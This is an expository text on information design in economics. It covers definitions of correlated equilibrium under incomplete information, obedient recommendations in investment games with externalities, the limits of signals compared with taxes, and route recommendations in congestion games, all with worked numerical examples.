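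### What the mediator may condition on

*Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges, 1993) compares five older versions of correlated equilibrium. In all five, the mediator knows no more than the players know collectively. The versions differ in what a recommendation may depend on.

| Concept | What the recommendations may depend on |
|---|---|
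| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing. Each player gets a complete plan, with an action for every signal they might have |
| Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | The receiver's own signal. The mediator draws the same kind of plans, but each player sees only the action for the signal they have |
| Communication equilibrium | The signals that players choose to report |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | Everyone's true signals, if no recommendation tells its receiver anything new about the others' signals |
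| Forges's Bayesian solution | Everyone's true signals |
| Belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium | Everyone's true signals and the state, if no recommendation tells its receiver anything new about either |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | Everyone's true signals and the state |

Every strategic-form correlated equilibrium is also an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium and a communication equilibrium, and all of these are Bayesian solutions. The agent-normal-form equilibria are also belief-invariant. Forges gave examples showing that no other inclusions hold among the five versions without the state.

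In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) use a small game in which access to the state doubles the players' payoffs. Two players each choose A or B, and two states are equally likely. Both players earn 1 if they choose the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2, and both earn 0 otherwise. Neither player has a signal.

Any pair of actions succeeds in one state and fails in the other, so it earns ½ on average. A mediator who does not know the state cannot improve on this, because the recommendations would have the same probabilities in both states. All five of Forges's versions therefore give each player ½.

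A mediator who can condition on the state tosses a fair coin. In state 1, both players hear "A" on heads and "B" on tails. In state 2, one player hears "A" and the other hears "B", with the roles depending on the coin. A player who hears "A" still thinks the two states are equally likely, but knows that the other player heard "A" if the state is 1 and "B" if it is 2. Choosing A then earns 1 for certain and choosing B earns 0, so both players obey.

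This plan is belief-invariant because each player learns nothing about the state from their own recommendation. It also doesn't need a mediator. Morris and Ui add a rare third state in which player 1 always prefers A and player 2 wants to do the opposite of player 1. The state depends on a random whole number *n*, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. The rare state occurs at 0, state 1 at odd numbers and state 2 at positive even numbers. Player 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, while player 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

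When *n* is 0, player 1 chooses A. When player 2 knows only that *n* is 0 or 1, 0 is slightly more likely, so player 2 chooses B. When player 1 knows only that *n* is 1 or 2, state 1 is slightly more likely, so player 1 matches player 2 by choosing B. The same reasoning applies at each higher *n*, so in the only equilibrium the players match in state 1 and differ in state 2. As the rare state becomes less likely, their behaviour approaches the mediator's plan.

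Belief-invariant equilibria interest theorists because an analyst may know what players believe without knowing what else correlates their choices. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, show that the possible outcomes depend only on the players' beliefs about the state, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. Forges had argued that the agent-normal-form version of correlated equilibrium was the right counterpart to Aumann's 1987 theorem about rational players. In *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited*, Forges (2006) re-examined some of the definitions because of a mistake in the earlier article. Bergemann and Morris now treat the belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium as the counterpart to Aumann's theorem.

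The belief-invariant and agent-normal-form versions differ, although in both a recommendation reveals nothing new to its receiver. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (Milchtaich, 2013) gives a pattern that distinguishes them. Two players each have one of two signals, "high" or "low", and choose between two actions at random. If both signals are high, they must choose the same action. Otherwise, they must choose different ones.

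A mediator who knows the signals can arrange this pattern. A mediator who doesn't know them must fix four actions in advance, one for each player after each signal. If player 1 plays A after "high", then player 2 must too, and both must play B after "low". They would then choose the same action when both signals are low, which the pattern rules out.

Communication equilibrium is the natural version when players have to volunteer their information. They must be willing to report truthfully and to obey, and must not gain by lying and then disobeying. The investing firm is in this position when the designer has to ask for its research result. Sending the firm a complete plan then works just as well as asking, as it does for any single player with two actions and two states.

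This changes if the firm can also invest on a small scale, with half the loss in a bad market and more than half the profit in a good one. A firm with a good result may then see in its plan that it would have had to stay out after a bad one. It can treat that as a warning and make the small investment only in those cases. A firm that only reports its result and is told one action cannot do this.

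Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, show how restrictive the need for truthful reporting can be. They study competing firms that report their own costs or demand to a mediator and receive price recommendations, as landlords did from RealPage's rent-setting software. If the private information is about costs, no mediator can do better than no communication. A firm with low costs earns more on each sale, so it gains the most when rivals charge more. To get truthful reports, the mediator would have to make rivals charge more after a low-cost report, but rivals want to charge less when they learn that a competitor has low costs.

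If the private information is about demand, sharing can work only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Even then, when sharing could raise the firms' total profit, they always earn less in the best communication equilibrium than in the best Bayes correlated equilibrium.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem matches each obedient rule with one equilibrium, but the same signals may allow others. Bergemann and Morris give an example with two firms that each earn 0.55 if both invest. A firm that invests alone earns 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one. The market is good with probability 0.1, and only firm 1 knows whether it is. In one equilibrium both firms always invest, so the maximum investment in any Bayes correlated equilibrium is 100%. In another, firm 2 never invests and firm 1 invests only in good markets.

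Suppose the designer wants to guarantee investment in every equilibrium. She can split the possibilities into numbered cases. Case 1 is the good market, and the others are bad ones with probabilities of just under 0.055, 0.030 and so on, each 0.55 times the one before, except for a last case that takes up the remaining probability. Firm 2 cannot tell case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4, and firm 1 cannot tell case 2 from case 3, or case 4 from case 5.

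Firm 1 invests in case 1 whatever firm 2 does. When firm 2 knows only that it is in case 1 or 2, case 1 has a probability of just over 0.1/0.155, or 0.645, which is high enough for firm 2 to invest. For the same reason, firm 1 then invests when it knows only that it is in case 2 or 3, and so on. This guarantees a probability of nearly 0.1/(1 − 0.55), or 22%, that both firms invest, and no other information could guarantee more. We get 100% instead of 22% only by assuming that the firms play the equilibrium the designer likes best. That assumption matters less in congestion games with very many drivers, where the equilibrium flow is often unique.

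In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer considers a designer who values a scheme by a weighted average of its best and worst equilibria. When payoffs are uncertain, the designer can do better in some games by telling players more than which action to take, even with 99% of the weight on the best equilibrium and 1% on the worst.

If the players know the payoffs, however, a fully pessimistic designer loses nothing by using recommendations. Players can always ignore messages that carry no information about payoffs and play a Nash equilibrium, so no scheme can guarantee a better result than the worst Nash equilibrium, which the designer can recommend. In some games, a designer who averages the best and worst results does lose by using recommendations.

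A version of Chicken with a milder crash shows how the unwanted equilibria arise. Each driver gets 4/3 if both dare and 5 if both yield. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mediator tells both to dare with probability 1/8, and otherwise tells one to dare and the other to yield. It is an equilibrium for both drivers to obey, and also for both to do the opposite of what they are told.

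Bergemann and colleagues show that, even when recommendations are not enough, a designer in a broad class of games can get as close as she likes to the best possible result with finitely many signals, each of which leaves its receiver with a different belief about the state. This is true whether she expects the best equilibrium, the worst or something in between.

Their proof depends on when two information structures are similar enough to produce similar behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues prove that outcomes are sure to be close only if, with high probability, the players are nearly certain that their beliefs are close, nearly certain that everyone is nearly certain of this, and so on without end. Case 20 of the investment example shows why close beliefs alone are not enough. Both firms know that the market is bad, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. They still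 invest, although they could both stay out if the bad market were common knowledge.

The theorem also allows every information structure and assumes that players can use signals without effort or expense. Many real designers have fewer options, such as a radio station that can only make public announcements. Economists who study how competing firms share information also often consider only normally distributed signals. Such limits rule out some Bayes correlated equilibria, but they cannot create outcomes outside the set. The same is true when several designers compete, because the players still end up with some information structure, even though no single designer controls it.

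Finally, the theorem applies to games where everyone acts once, at the same time, after the signals have gone out. In Chicken, if both drivers hear "yield" and obey, each will wish they had dared when they see the other swerve. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) proposes a stricter concept, Bayes stable equilibrium, for cases where players can see each other's decisions and change their own, such as firms entering a market. It allows only outcomes in which nobody would want to change their decision after seeing what the others did. In Chicken, that leaves the two outcomes in which one driver dares and the other yields, so the average payoff per driver is 4.5, against 5.25 with the best card mix. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends the theorem to games with several rounds, where a recommendation may depend on what players have already done.

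## How correlated signals manage externalities

A recommendation can change what a player does by revealing something about the payoff state and about what the other players have heard. If a government recommends investing more often in good markets than in bad ones, a firm told to invest learns that the market is more likely to be good. In Chicken, both drivers know the payoffs, so a driver who hears "dare" learns only that the other has heard "yield". When the payoffs are uncertain, a designer can use both effects and adjust them separately.

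The investment problem with two firms is an example. The odds and the payoffs from investing (0.55 in a good market, −1 in a bad one) are the same as before, but each firm also gets an extra payoff *e* if both invest. *e* is positive if the firms help each other, for example by drawing customers to the same district, and negative if they crowd each other. Neither firm has a signal of its own, and the government wants as many firms as possible to invest.

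### The highest investment the government can get

The firms are identical, so we need only consider rules that treat them alike. If a rule that treated them differently were best, the same rule with the firms swapped would be just as good, and so would the average of the two, which treats them alike.

Let *G* and *B* again be the probabilities that a given firm invests in a good and a bad market, and let *g* and *b* be the probabilities that both firms invest. A firm obeys the recommendation to invest if

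½(0.55*G* − *B*) + ½*e*(*g* + *b*) ≥ 0.

The first term depends on what the firm learns about the market, and the second on what it learns about the other firm. The government can hold *G* and *B* fixed and still change *g* and *b* by making the two recommendations coincide more or less often.

It is best for the government to have both firms invest in every good market, so *G* and *g* are both 1. A firm that hears "stay out" then knows that the market is bad, and obeys. That leaves

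*B* ≤ 0.55 + *e*(1 + *b*).

If *e* is 0, *b* drops out and *B* can be 0.55, as with a single firm.

If *e* is 0.1, the government wants *b* to be as large as possible, so it sets *b* equal to *B* and always gives both firms the same recommendation. Then *B* ≤ 0.65 + 0.1*B*, so *B* can be as high as 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72. A public announcement can achieve this. A firm that hears "invest" thinks the market is good with probability 1/1.722, or 0.581. Investing alone would lose 0.1 on average, but the firm is sure that the other will invest too, which adds 0.1 and exactly offsets the loss.

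If *e* is −0.1, the government wants *b* to be as small as possible. It can set *b* to 0 by never sending both firms into a bad market, and *B* can then be 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45:

| | Both invest | Only firm 1 invests | Only firm 2 invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good market | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad market | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

A firm that hears "invest" now thinks the market is good with probability 1/1.45, or 0.69. It expects to gain 0.069 from the market and lose 0.069 from crowding, so it breaks even. The recommendations must be private because a firm invests alone only in bad markets. If it learned that the other firm was staying out, it would stay out too.

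Let *x* be the profit in a good market. The highest *B* is (*x* + *e*)/(1 − *e*) when *e* is positive and *x* + *e* when *e* is negative. Bergemann and Morris derive both formulas in their survey *Information Design*, but their condition for the negative case appears to be a misprint. They require *x* to be above ½ and the size of *e* to be at most *x* − ½, which would make the probability that neither firm invests in a bad market, 1 − 2(*x* + *e*), zero or negative. The formula holds when *x* + *e* is at most ½, so if *x* = 0.55, *e* must be −0.05 or lower. If crowding is milder than that, the government must sometimes send both firms into a bad market to reach the highest *B*, which is *x*/(1 − 2*e*), or 0.53 when *x* = 0.55 and *e* = −0.02.

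### Public and private signals

The same calculation gives the highest *B* for other ways of linking the recommendations:

| Extra payoff if both invest | Same recommendation to both | Separate draws for each firm in a bad market | Together in a bad market as rarely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.722 | 0.699 | 0.688 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| −0.1 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.45 |

Actions are strategic complements if each player gains more from acting when others act too, and strategic substitutes if each gains less. With complements, a firm is more willing to enter a doubtful market if it is sure others will enter too, and a public signal makes it sure. With substitutes, a firm is less willing to enter if it expects others to, so in bad markets the government keeps firms from entering together and does not let them know when it is doing so.

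Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* that players also respond more strongly to public information when their actions are complements. This makes total activity more volatile.

The advantage of public signals depends on the firms playing the equilibrium the government prefers. When *e* is 0.1, a firm that invests alone after the announcement loses 0.1, so both firms staying out is also an equilibrium. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, work out how much a designer can guarantee in games with complements. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in *On Information Design in Games*, had already solved the problem for an example with two identical firms.

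In the game above, the government can guarantee a *B* as close to 0.632 as it likes. At 0.632, a firm would break even if it thought the other equally likely to invest or stay out (0.55 + 0.05 × 1.632 = 0.632). The government needs private signals for this, similar to those in the numbered cases earlier. With public announcements, it can guarantee only about 0.55.

Private signals can also raise investment more than public ones when investments are complements and the firms differ. In an example from Morris and colleagues, investing costs 7 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2. It returns 9 in a good market and nothing in a bad one, plus 3 if the other firm also invests. The two markets are again equally likely. In the best obedient rule, firm 1 always invests, while firm 2 invests in every good market and in four fifths of bad ones, so on average 1.9 firms invest. Public announcements can achieve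 at most 1.8, because firm 1 would know when firm 2 was staying out, infer that the market was bad, and stay out too.

With substitutes, players have a reason to act differently, but they may also want accurate information, which tends to make them act alike. Bergemann and Morris studied this conflict in markets where firms choose how much to produce without knowing the level of demand. Each firm wants to produce more when demand is high and less when its rivals produce more. Precise information helps each firm respond to demand, but it also leads all the firms to expand together. For some parameters, the firms' joint profit is highest when each receives a separate, noisy signal of demand. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that also have private information. With substitutes, the designer pushes the firms' actions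 as far apart as possible, even if those actions then respond less to the shared state.

The designer's aims can matter more than whether the actions are complements or substitutes. Suppose the government only wants at least one firm to invest, and *e* is 0. It can recommend investing to both firms in a good market and to one randomly chosen firm in a bad market. A firm that hears "invest" thinks the market is good with probability 2/3 and expects to earn 0.033, so it invests. This way, there is always an investor. With public announcements, the government could ensure this at most 77.5% of the time.

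Smolin and Yamashita (2022), in *Information Design in Smooth Games*, found something similar in a market where two firms set prices. A designer who cares mainly about profits makes the firms' prices rise and fall together. Once the designer gives enough weight to consumers, the best design switches abruptly to one that makes the prices move in opposite directions.

### The cost that obedience leaves out

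The government in this example wants firms to invest, perhaps because each firm's investment benefits the other. Suppose each firm gets an extra payoff *z* whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. A positive *z* could represent trained workers moving between firms, and a negative *z* could represent pollution.

Bergemann and Morris point out that *z* has no effect on the firms' best responses. Firm 1 gets *z* if firm 2 invests and cannot affect firm 2's decision, so *z* cancels when firm 1 compares investing with not investing. The obedient rules are therefore the same whether *z* is 0, 1 or −100. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, call games strategically equivalent if they differ only by such terms.

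A firm takes only part of the crowding cost into account. When *e* is −0.1, it considers the 0.1 it loses if the other firm invests, but ignores the loss of 0.1 that its own investment causes the other firm.

In general, if player *i* takes *a*ᵢ instead of *a*ᵢ′, the total payoff of the group changes by

[*u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*) − *u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*)] + Σ [*u*ⱼ((*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*) − *u*ⱼ((*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*)],

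where the sum runs over the other players *j*. The sum is the externality, and the obedience inequality contains only the first bracket. Signals change how likely the player thinks each combination of *a*₋ᵢ and *θ* is, but they never add the missing sum. Pigou's tax, set equal to the harm, does add it.

A tax can also be raised as the harm grows, but the most that signals can reduce investment stays the same. Suppose the market is good with probability 0.9, *e* is 0, and each firm's investment costs the other 0.8. Without further information, both firms always invest, although each investment does more harm than good. The designer can recommend staying out in every bad market and in 20.2% of good ones, which leaves a firm that hears "stay out" just willing to obey. Each firm still invests 71.8% of the time, and no signals could lower that figure even if the harm were 80. A tax of 0.8 would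 stop the investment altogether.

### Two investors in one project

Signals and taxes can also correct different parts of the same externality. Smolin and Yamashita study investors in a project of unknown quality, where the return on each unit invested rises with quality and falls with total investment.

In a simple version with two investors, investor *i* earns *a*ᵢ(*θ* − *a*₁ − *a*₂), where *a*ᵢ is the amount invested and the quality *θ* is 6 or 12 with equal probability. Each additional unit one investor puts in lowers the return on every unit the other has invested by 1, so the harm equals the other's investment. To maximize their combined earnings, the two would invest *θ*/2 in total.

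An obedient investor's recommended amount satisfies E[*θ* − 2*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ | *a*ᵢ] = 0, where E[· | *a*ᵢ] is the expected value given the recommendation. Averaging over all recommendations gives 9 = 2E[*a*ᵢ] + E[*a*ⱼ] for each investor, so each invests 3 on average under any information structure. Bergemann and Morris note the same limit for competing producers, whose average output a designer would like to lower but cannot. Signals can only change how investment varies with quality and between investors.

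| | Total investment if quality is 6 | Total investment if quality is 12 | Expected total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Both investors know the quality | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Only one investor knows it | 4.5 | 7.5 | 20.25 |
| No information, tax of 2.25 per unit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Both know it, tax of 1.5 or 3 per unit | 3 | 6 | 22.5 |

The returns in the table include the tax revenue, which the investors could receive back as a lump sum.

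For each extra unit of quality, the two investors together should invest half a unit more. If both know the quality, they invest two thirds of a unit more, because each ignores the harm to the other. If only one knows it, the other's investment stays at 3, and the informed investor adds exactly half a unit. Smolin and Yamashita prove that informing one investor fully and the rest not at all is best for any number of investors and any distribution of quality.

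The tax on uninformed investors, by contrast, lowers average investment from 6 to the ideal 4.5 but leaves it unrelated to quality. The two remedies have equal gains of 2.25 only because of the numbers chosen here. Reaching 22.5 requires a policy that both lowers average investment to 4.5 and ties investment to quality.

### When correlation or hiding the state can help

If everyone knows the state, a designer can only correlate the players' actions. This is useless in the investors' game. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference between investor *i*'s recommended amount and the Nash amount, *θ*/3. Obedience then requires 2*d*ᵢ + E[*d*ⱼ | *d*ᵢ] = 0. Multiplying by *d*ᵢ and averaging gives 2E[*d*ᵢ²] + E[*d*₁*d*₂] = 0 for each investor. Adding the two equations gives

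E[*d*₁²] + E[*d*₂²] + E[(*d*₁ + *d*₂)²] = 0.

Squares cannot be negative, so both differences are always zero, and the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium.

The game has a potential, a single function whose change equals any player's gain when that player alone changes action. Here it is *θ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − *a*₁*a*₂, which is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) proves that a game with a smooth, strictly concave potential has exactly one correlated equilibrium if the players choose from closed and bounded ranges of actions.

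Some environmental problems are of this kind. In *Coarse correlated equilibria in an abatement game*, Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014) find that correlated equilibrium cannot improve on Nash in a standard model of countries deciding how much pollution to cut. The countries can do better if each must decide in advance whether to follow the whole plan, as in the weaker condition described earlier for auctions. Signals alone cannot produce this improvement, because a country that could reconsider after hearing its recommendation would depart from the plan. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) reports the same contrast between the two conditions for a class of symmetric two-player games.

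Correlation alone helps in Chicken, where each driver's best action depends on what the other does. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) proves that, outside borderline cases, a Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise is an average of other correlated equilibria. If a designer scores each outcome, at least one of those equilibria has an expected score as high as the Nash equilibrium's, and one has a strictly higher score unless they all score the same. A Nash equilibrium in which only two players randomise is never such an average, although another correlated equilibrium may have a higher total payoff, as in Chicken.

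If the players' best actions do not depend on one another, as with the two firms when *e* is 0, correlation makes no difference and only hiding the state can help. Suppose good and bad markets are again equally likely and each investment lowers the other firm's payoff by 0.8. If the firms know the state, both invest in good markets, and each earns ½(0.55 − 0.8) = −0.125 on average. If they know nothing, they stay out and get 0, which is the best they can do as a group.

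Hiding information can also encourage investment that benefits others. If *z* is 1.5, each firm earns 1.025 on average when both know the state. If the government recommends investing in all good markets and 55% of bad ones, each earns 1.163. Each would earn 1.275 if both always invested, but they would need a subsidy to do so.

In other games, the designer has to both correlate the actions and hide the state. Suppose *z* is 0 and crowding costs each firm 0.4 if both invest. In a good market, a lone investor earns 0.55, while two investors earn only 0.15 each. Firms that know the market is good will both invest, since investing still earns 0.15 and staying out earns 0, and correlation alone cannot prevent this. Their expected total payoff is 0.15.

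The government can instead pick one firm at random in each good market and recommend that it invest. It recommends staying out to the other firm, and to both firms in bad markets. A firm told to invest earns 0.55. A firm told to stay out thinks the market is good with probability only 1/3 and would lose 0.617 on average by investing, so it stays out. The firms' expected total is now 0.275 without a tax, the most they could earn together under any arrangement. With the best public announcement, their expected total is 0.221. The government announces "good" in every good market and in 10.7% of bad ones, which leaves just enough doubt for one firm to stay out while the other invests.

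Neither method works if the harmful action is each player's best choice in every state, whatever the others do. Suppose investing earned 0.1 in a bad market instead of losing 1, and each investment again cost the other firm 0.8, with no crowding. Both firms would then invest whatever signals they received, and each would average 0.325 − 0.8 = −0.475. A tax of 0.8 on each investment would stop both firms from investing.

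## Route recommendations in congestion games

In the games so far, each player could noticeably affect the others. A single driver barely changes anyone's journey, but drivers together can delay one another a great deal. Economists model this with congestion games, in which each player chooses an action that uses one or more shared resources, such as roads, and each resource becomes worse for its users as more players use it.

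With very many players, it is easier to track the share who take each action than each player's choice. The flow *y* lists these shares, and *y*ᵣ is the share who take action *r*. The payoff of action *r*, *u*ᵣ(*y*, *θ*), depends only on the flow and the payoff state *θ*. In traffic, this payoff is the negative of the travel cost.

### Wardrop equilibrium and the potential

A flow is a Wardrop equilibrium if no one could do better by switching to another available action. Wardrop introduced the idea in 1952 in work on road traffic. For example, suppose that the travel time on route A is *y*, the share of drivers on it, and that the travel time on route B is always 1. As long as some drivers take B, A is faster, so drivers on B switch. In the only equilibrium, everyone takes A and has a travel time of 1.

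The drivers could lower their average cost, *y*² + (1 − *y*), to its minimum of ¾ if half of them took each route. Those on A would then have a cost of ½ and those on B a cost of 1. This wouldn't be an equilibrium because each driver on B could move to A and lower their cost by ½. A driver who moves ignores the externality. Each other driver on A is delayed only slightly, but the delays add up to *y*.

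Like the game with two investors, a congestion game has a potential. With very many players, the potential's slope in the share of players choosing an action equals that action's payoff. The potential is minus the total area under the roads' cost curves, each measured up to the traffic on that road. For the two routes, it is −(*y*²/2 + 1 − *y*). As drivers move from B to A, it rises at the rate 1 − *y*, which is what each of them saves. It therefore rises as long as drivers gain by switching, and it peaks at the equilibrium, *y* = 1.

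The total cost contains *y*² where the potential contains *y*²/2. Selfish drivers therefore split between the routes as if they were jointly minimising a total that counts only half the cost of congestion on A.

### Obedience when there are many players

A designer can now recommend actions by drawing a flow *y* with probability *μ*(*y* | *θ*) in state *θ*, then picking players at random so that a share *y*ᵣ of them hear "*r*". They have no reason to switch to another action *s* if

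Σ [*u*ᵣ(*y*, *θ*) − *u*ₛ(*y*, *θ*)] *y*ᵣ *μ*(*y* | *θ*) *ψ*(*θ*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over flows and states, and *ψ* is the common prior. The factor *y*ᵣ is there because a player is more likely to hear "*r*" when the designer sends many people to *r*.

Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, call a rule that satisfies these inequalities a Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium. It differs from the version for finitely many players only in that the flow is the same on both sides of each inequality, because a single player is too small to change the flow by switching routes.

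This is an approximation, since if one of 100 drivers moved to A, it would become 0.01 slower. *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2023) justifies it by proving that Bayes correlated equilibria approach Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibria as the number of players grows and each one's weight shrinks to zero. Conversely, every Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium is the limit of rules that finitely many players would nearly obey.

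### Two roads and an accident

Suppose that an accident happens on route A with probability ¼ and raises its cost from *y* to *y* + 1, while B still costs 1. Koessler and colleagues use the same numbers for firms deciding whether to enter a market without knowing whether production will cost 0 or 1. Entering the market corresponds to taking A.

Public information cannot bring the average cost below 1. After any public announcement, all drivers agree on some probability *r* of an accident, and they join A until its expected cost, *y* + *r*, reaches 1. Every driver then has an expected cost of 1 on either route.

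With private recommendations, let *c* be the share of drivers the designer sends to A when it is clear, and *d* the share after an accident. Compared with taking B, the drivers on A each save 1 − *c* when it is clear and lose *d* after an accident. The average saving is therefore

¾*c*(1 − *c*) − ¼*d*².

A driver who hears "A" obeys if this is at least zero. A driver who hears "B" obeys if

¾(1 − *c*)² ≤ ¼*d*(1 − *d*).

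The left side is the gain that drivers on B miss by not taking a clear road, and the right side is the loss they avoid by staying off a road with an accident.

This inequality requires the designer to send some drivers to A after an accident. If *d* were 0, A would cost 1 after an accident, the same as B. A driver told "B" could then take A without risk, so the designer could not keep anyone off A when it was clear. The drivers sent to A after an accident each have a cost of 1 + *d*, and the delay they cause gives drivers told "B" a reason to obey.

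At the best scheme, drivers who hear "B" are just willing to obey, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The average saving then simplifies to ¾(1 − *c*) − ¼*d*, which is largest when *c* is ¾ and *d* is ¼. Both kinds of driver obey:

- A driver hears "B" with probability ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 when A is clear and ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 after an accident, so the two cases are equally likely. A would cost ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1.25 = 1 on average, the same as B.
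- A driver hears "A" with probability ¾ × ¾ = 9/16 when A is clear and ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 after an accident, so the chance of an accident is 1 in 10. A costs 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.8 on average, less than B.

Since a driver hears "A" five times in eight, the average cost is ⅝ × 0.8 + ⅜ × 1 = 0.875.

| | Share on A if clear | Share on A after an accident | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
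| Everyone knows the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best recommendations | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.875 |
| No information, toll of 0.375 on A | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.859 |
| Lowest possible cost | 1/2 | 0 | 0.8125 |

As in the investors' game, the toll itself does not count as a cost.

A toll that depends on the state can minimize total travel time. The toll equals the delay that one more driver on A causes the others, which is ½ when half the drivers are on a clear road and zero when the road is empty after an accident. Here a constant toll of ½ would also work if drivers knew about accidents.

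Recommendations reduce the average share of drivers on A from 75% to 62.5%. In the game with two investors, no information could change the average investment, because each investor could always invest slightly more or less. A driver who is told to take A strictly prefers it but cannot take more of it, and this slack lets the designer lower the average.

For a general accident probability *q*, Koessler and colleagues find that the best recommendations send a fraction 1 − √*q*/2 of drivers to A when it is clear and (1 − √*q*)/2 after an accident.

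| Chance of an accident | Share on A if clear | Share on A after an accident | Average saving | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.2475 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 49% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.1275 |
| 81% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0475 |

When accidents are rare, drivers face little risk on A, and recommendations achieve less than a fifth of the gain a toll could. Recommendations do nearly as well as a toll when accidents are common, but the possible gain is then smaller.

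### How private the messages must be

The designer can produce these flows by dividing drivers into four equal groups and sending each group one message. If A is clear, three groups picked at random hear "A", and after an accident only one does. The random choice matters because a group that always heard "B" on clear days would learn to ignore the message.

If each group must move as a block, the lowest achievable average cost is higher with fewer groups. With two equal groups, the flow on A can only be 0, ½ or 1, and no obedient scheme brings the average cost below 1. With three groups, the lowest average cost is about 0.917. In *Incentive Design for Large Congestion Games*, Zhang (2022) lets the planner choose the number and size of the groups as well as the recommendations, and finds that the groups can differ in size only up to a limit that depends on the traffic pattern the planner wants.

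A navigation app could make a separate random draw for each driver instead of using groups, recommending A with probability ¾ if A is clear and ¼ after an accident. With very many drivers, the share sent to each route would almost exactly match the intended share. The recommendations would then be correlated only because they all depend on whether there was an accident.

Randomising the flow itself would not help here. For a given average share on A, randomising raises the average of (1 − *c*)², the temptation for drivers told "B" to take A instead, and lowers the average of *d*(1 − *d*), the loss that deters them. Koessler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games with two actions, under conditions on how payoffs vary with the flow.

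### When recommendations reach the lowest possible cost

The accident example has a gap between the best recommendations and the best toll, but some pairs of roads don't. Cianfanelli (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, gives a condition for this when travel times on two roads rise linearly with traffic. Road 1 takes *k*₁*f*₁ + *b*₁ and road 2 takes *k*₂*f*₂ + *b*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of drivers on them. The designer knows the delays *b*₁ and *b*₂, but the drivers don't. Let *x* be *b*₁ − *b*₂, the extra time road 1 takes when both roads are empty.

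One more driver on road 1 pays *k*₁*f*₁ + *b*₁ and costs the others *k*₁*f*₁ in total. The total cost is lowest when the sum of these is the same on both roads, so 2*k*₁*f*₁ + *b*₁ = 2*k*₂*f*₂ + *b*₂. It follows that road 1 takes *x*/2 longer than road 2 under the best flow, and that

*f*₁ = (2*k*₂ − *x*)/(2(*k*₁ + *k*₂)).

Drivers who hear "road 1" obey if the average of *f*₁ × *x*/2 is at most zero. After substituting for *f*₁, this becomes

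Var(*x*) ≥ E[*x*](2*k*₂ − E[*x*]),

where Var(*x*) is the variance of *x*. The matching condition for road 2 is Var(*x*) ≥ −E[*x*](2*k*₁ + E[*x*]).

If the two roads are equally fast on average when empty, E[*x*] is 0 and both conditions hold. Otherwise, drivers on the slower road need a reason to stay there, which enough uncertainty can provide. In the accident example, with A as road 1, *x* is −1 when A is clear and 0 after an accident. Its mean is −¾ and its variance is 3/16, below the 15/16 that the condition for road 2 requires.

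These conditions apply when the formula for *f*₁ gives a share between 0 and 1 in every state. Cianfanelli uses an example from Das, Kamenica and Mirka that falls outside that range. One road costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, however many drivers use it. The other costs ⅓ plus twice the share of drivers on it. The average cost is ½ whether or not drivers know the state. The best flow sends everyone to the first road when it costs 0 and five sixths of them when it costs 1, for an average cost of 17/36, or about 0.472.

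Drivers obey these recommendations. A driver who hears "first road" believes that the first road costs 1 with probability 5/11 (about 0.455) and expects the second to cost 16/33 (about 0.485). A driver who hears "second road" knows that the first road costs 1 and the second costs ⅔.

With more than two roads, recommendations can still minimize total travel time if all the roads are equally fast on average when empty, their delays are uncorrelated, and the best flow uses every road in every state. They can fail if the delays are correlated. Cianfanelli gives an example with three roads in which drivers told to take road 1 would rather take road 2, because delays on the two roads tend to occur together.

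### Correlation without uncertainty

If everyone knows that A is clear, recommendations don't help. A costs less than 1 unless every driver is on it, so a driver told to take B can infer that A costs less than B. Randomising the recommendations doesn't change this, because A never costs more than B.

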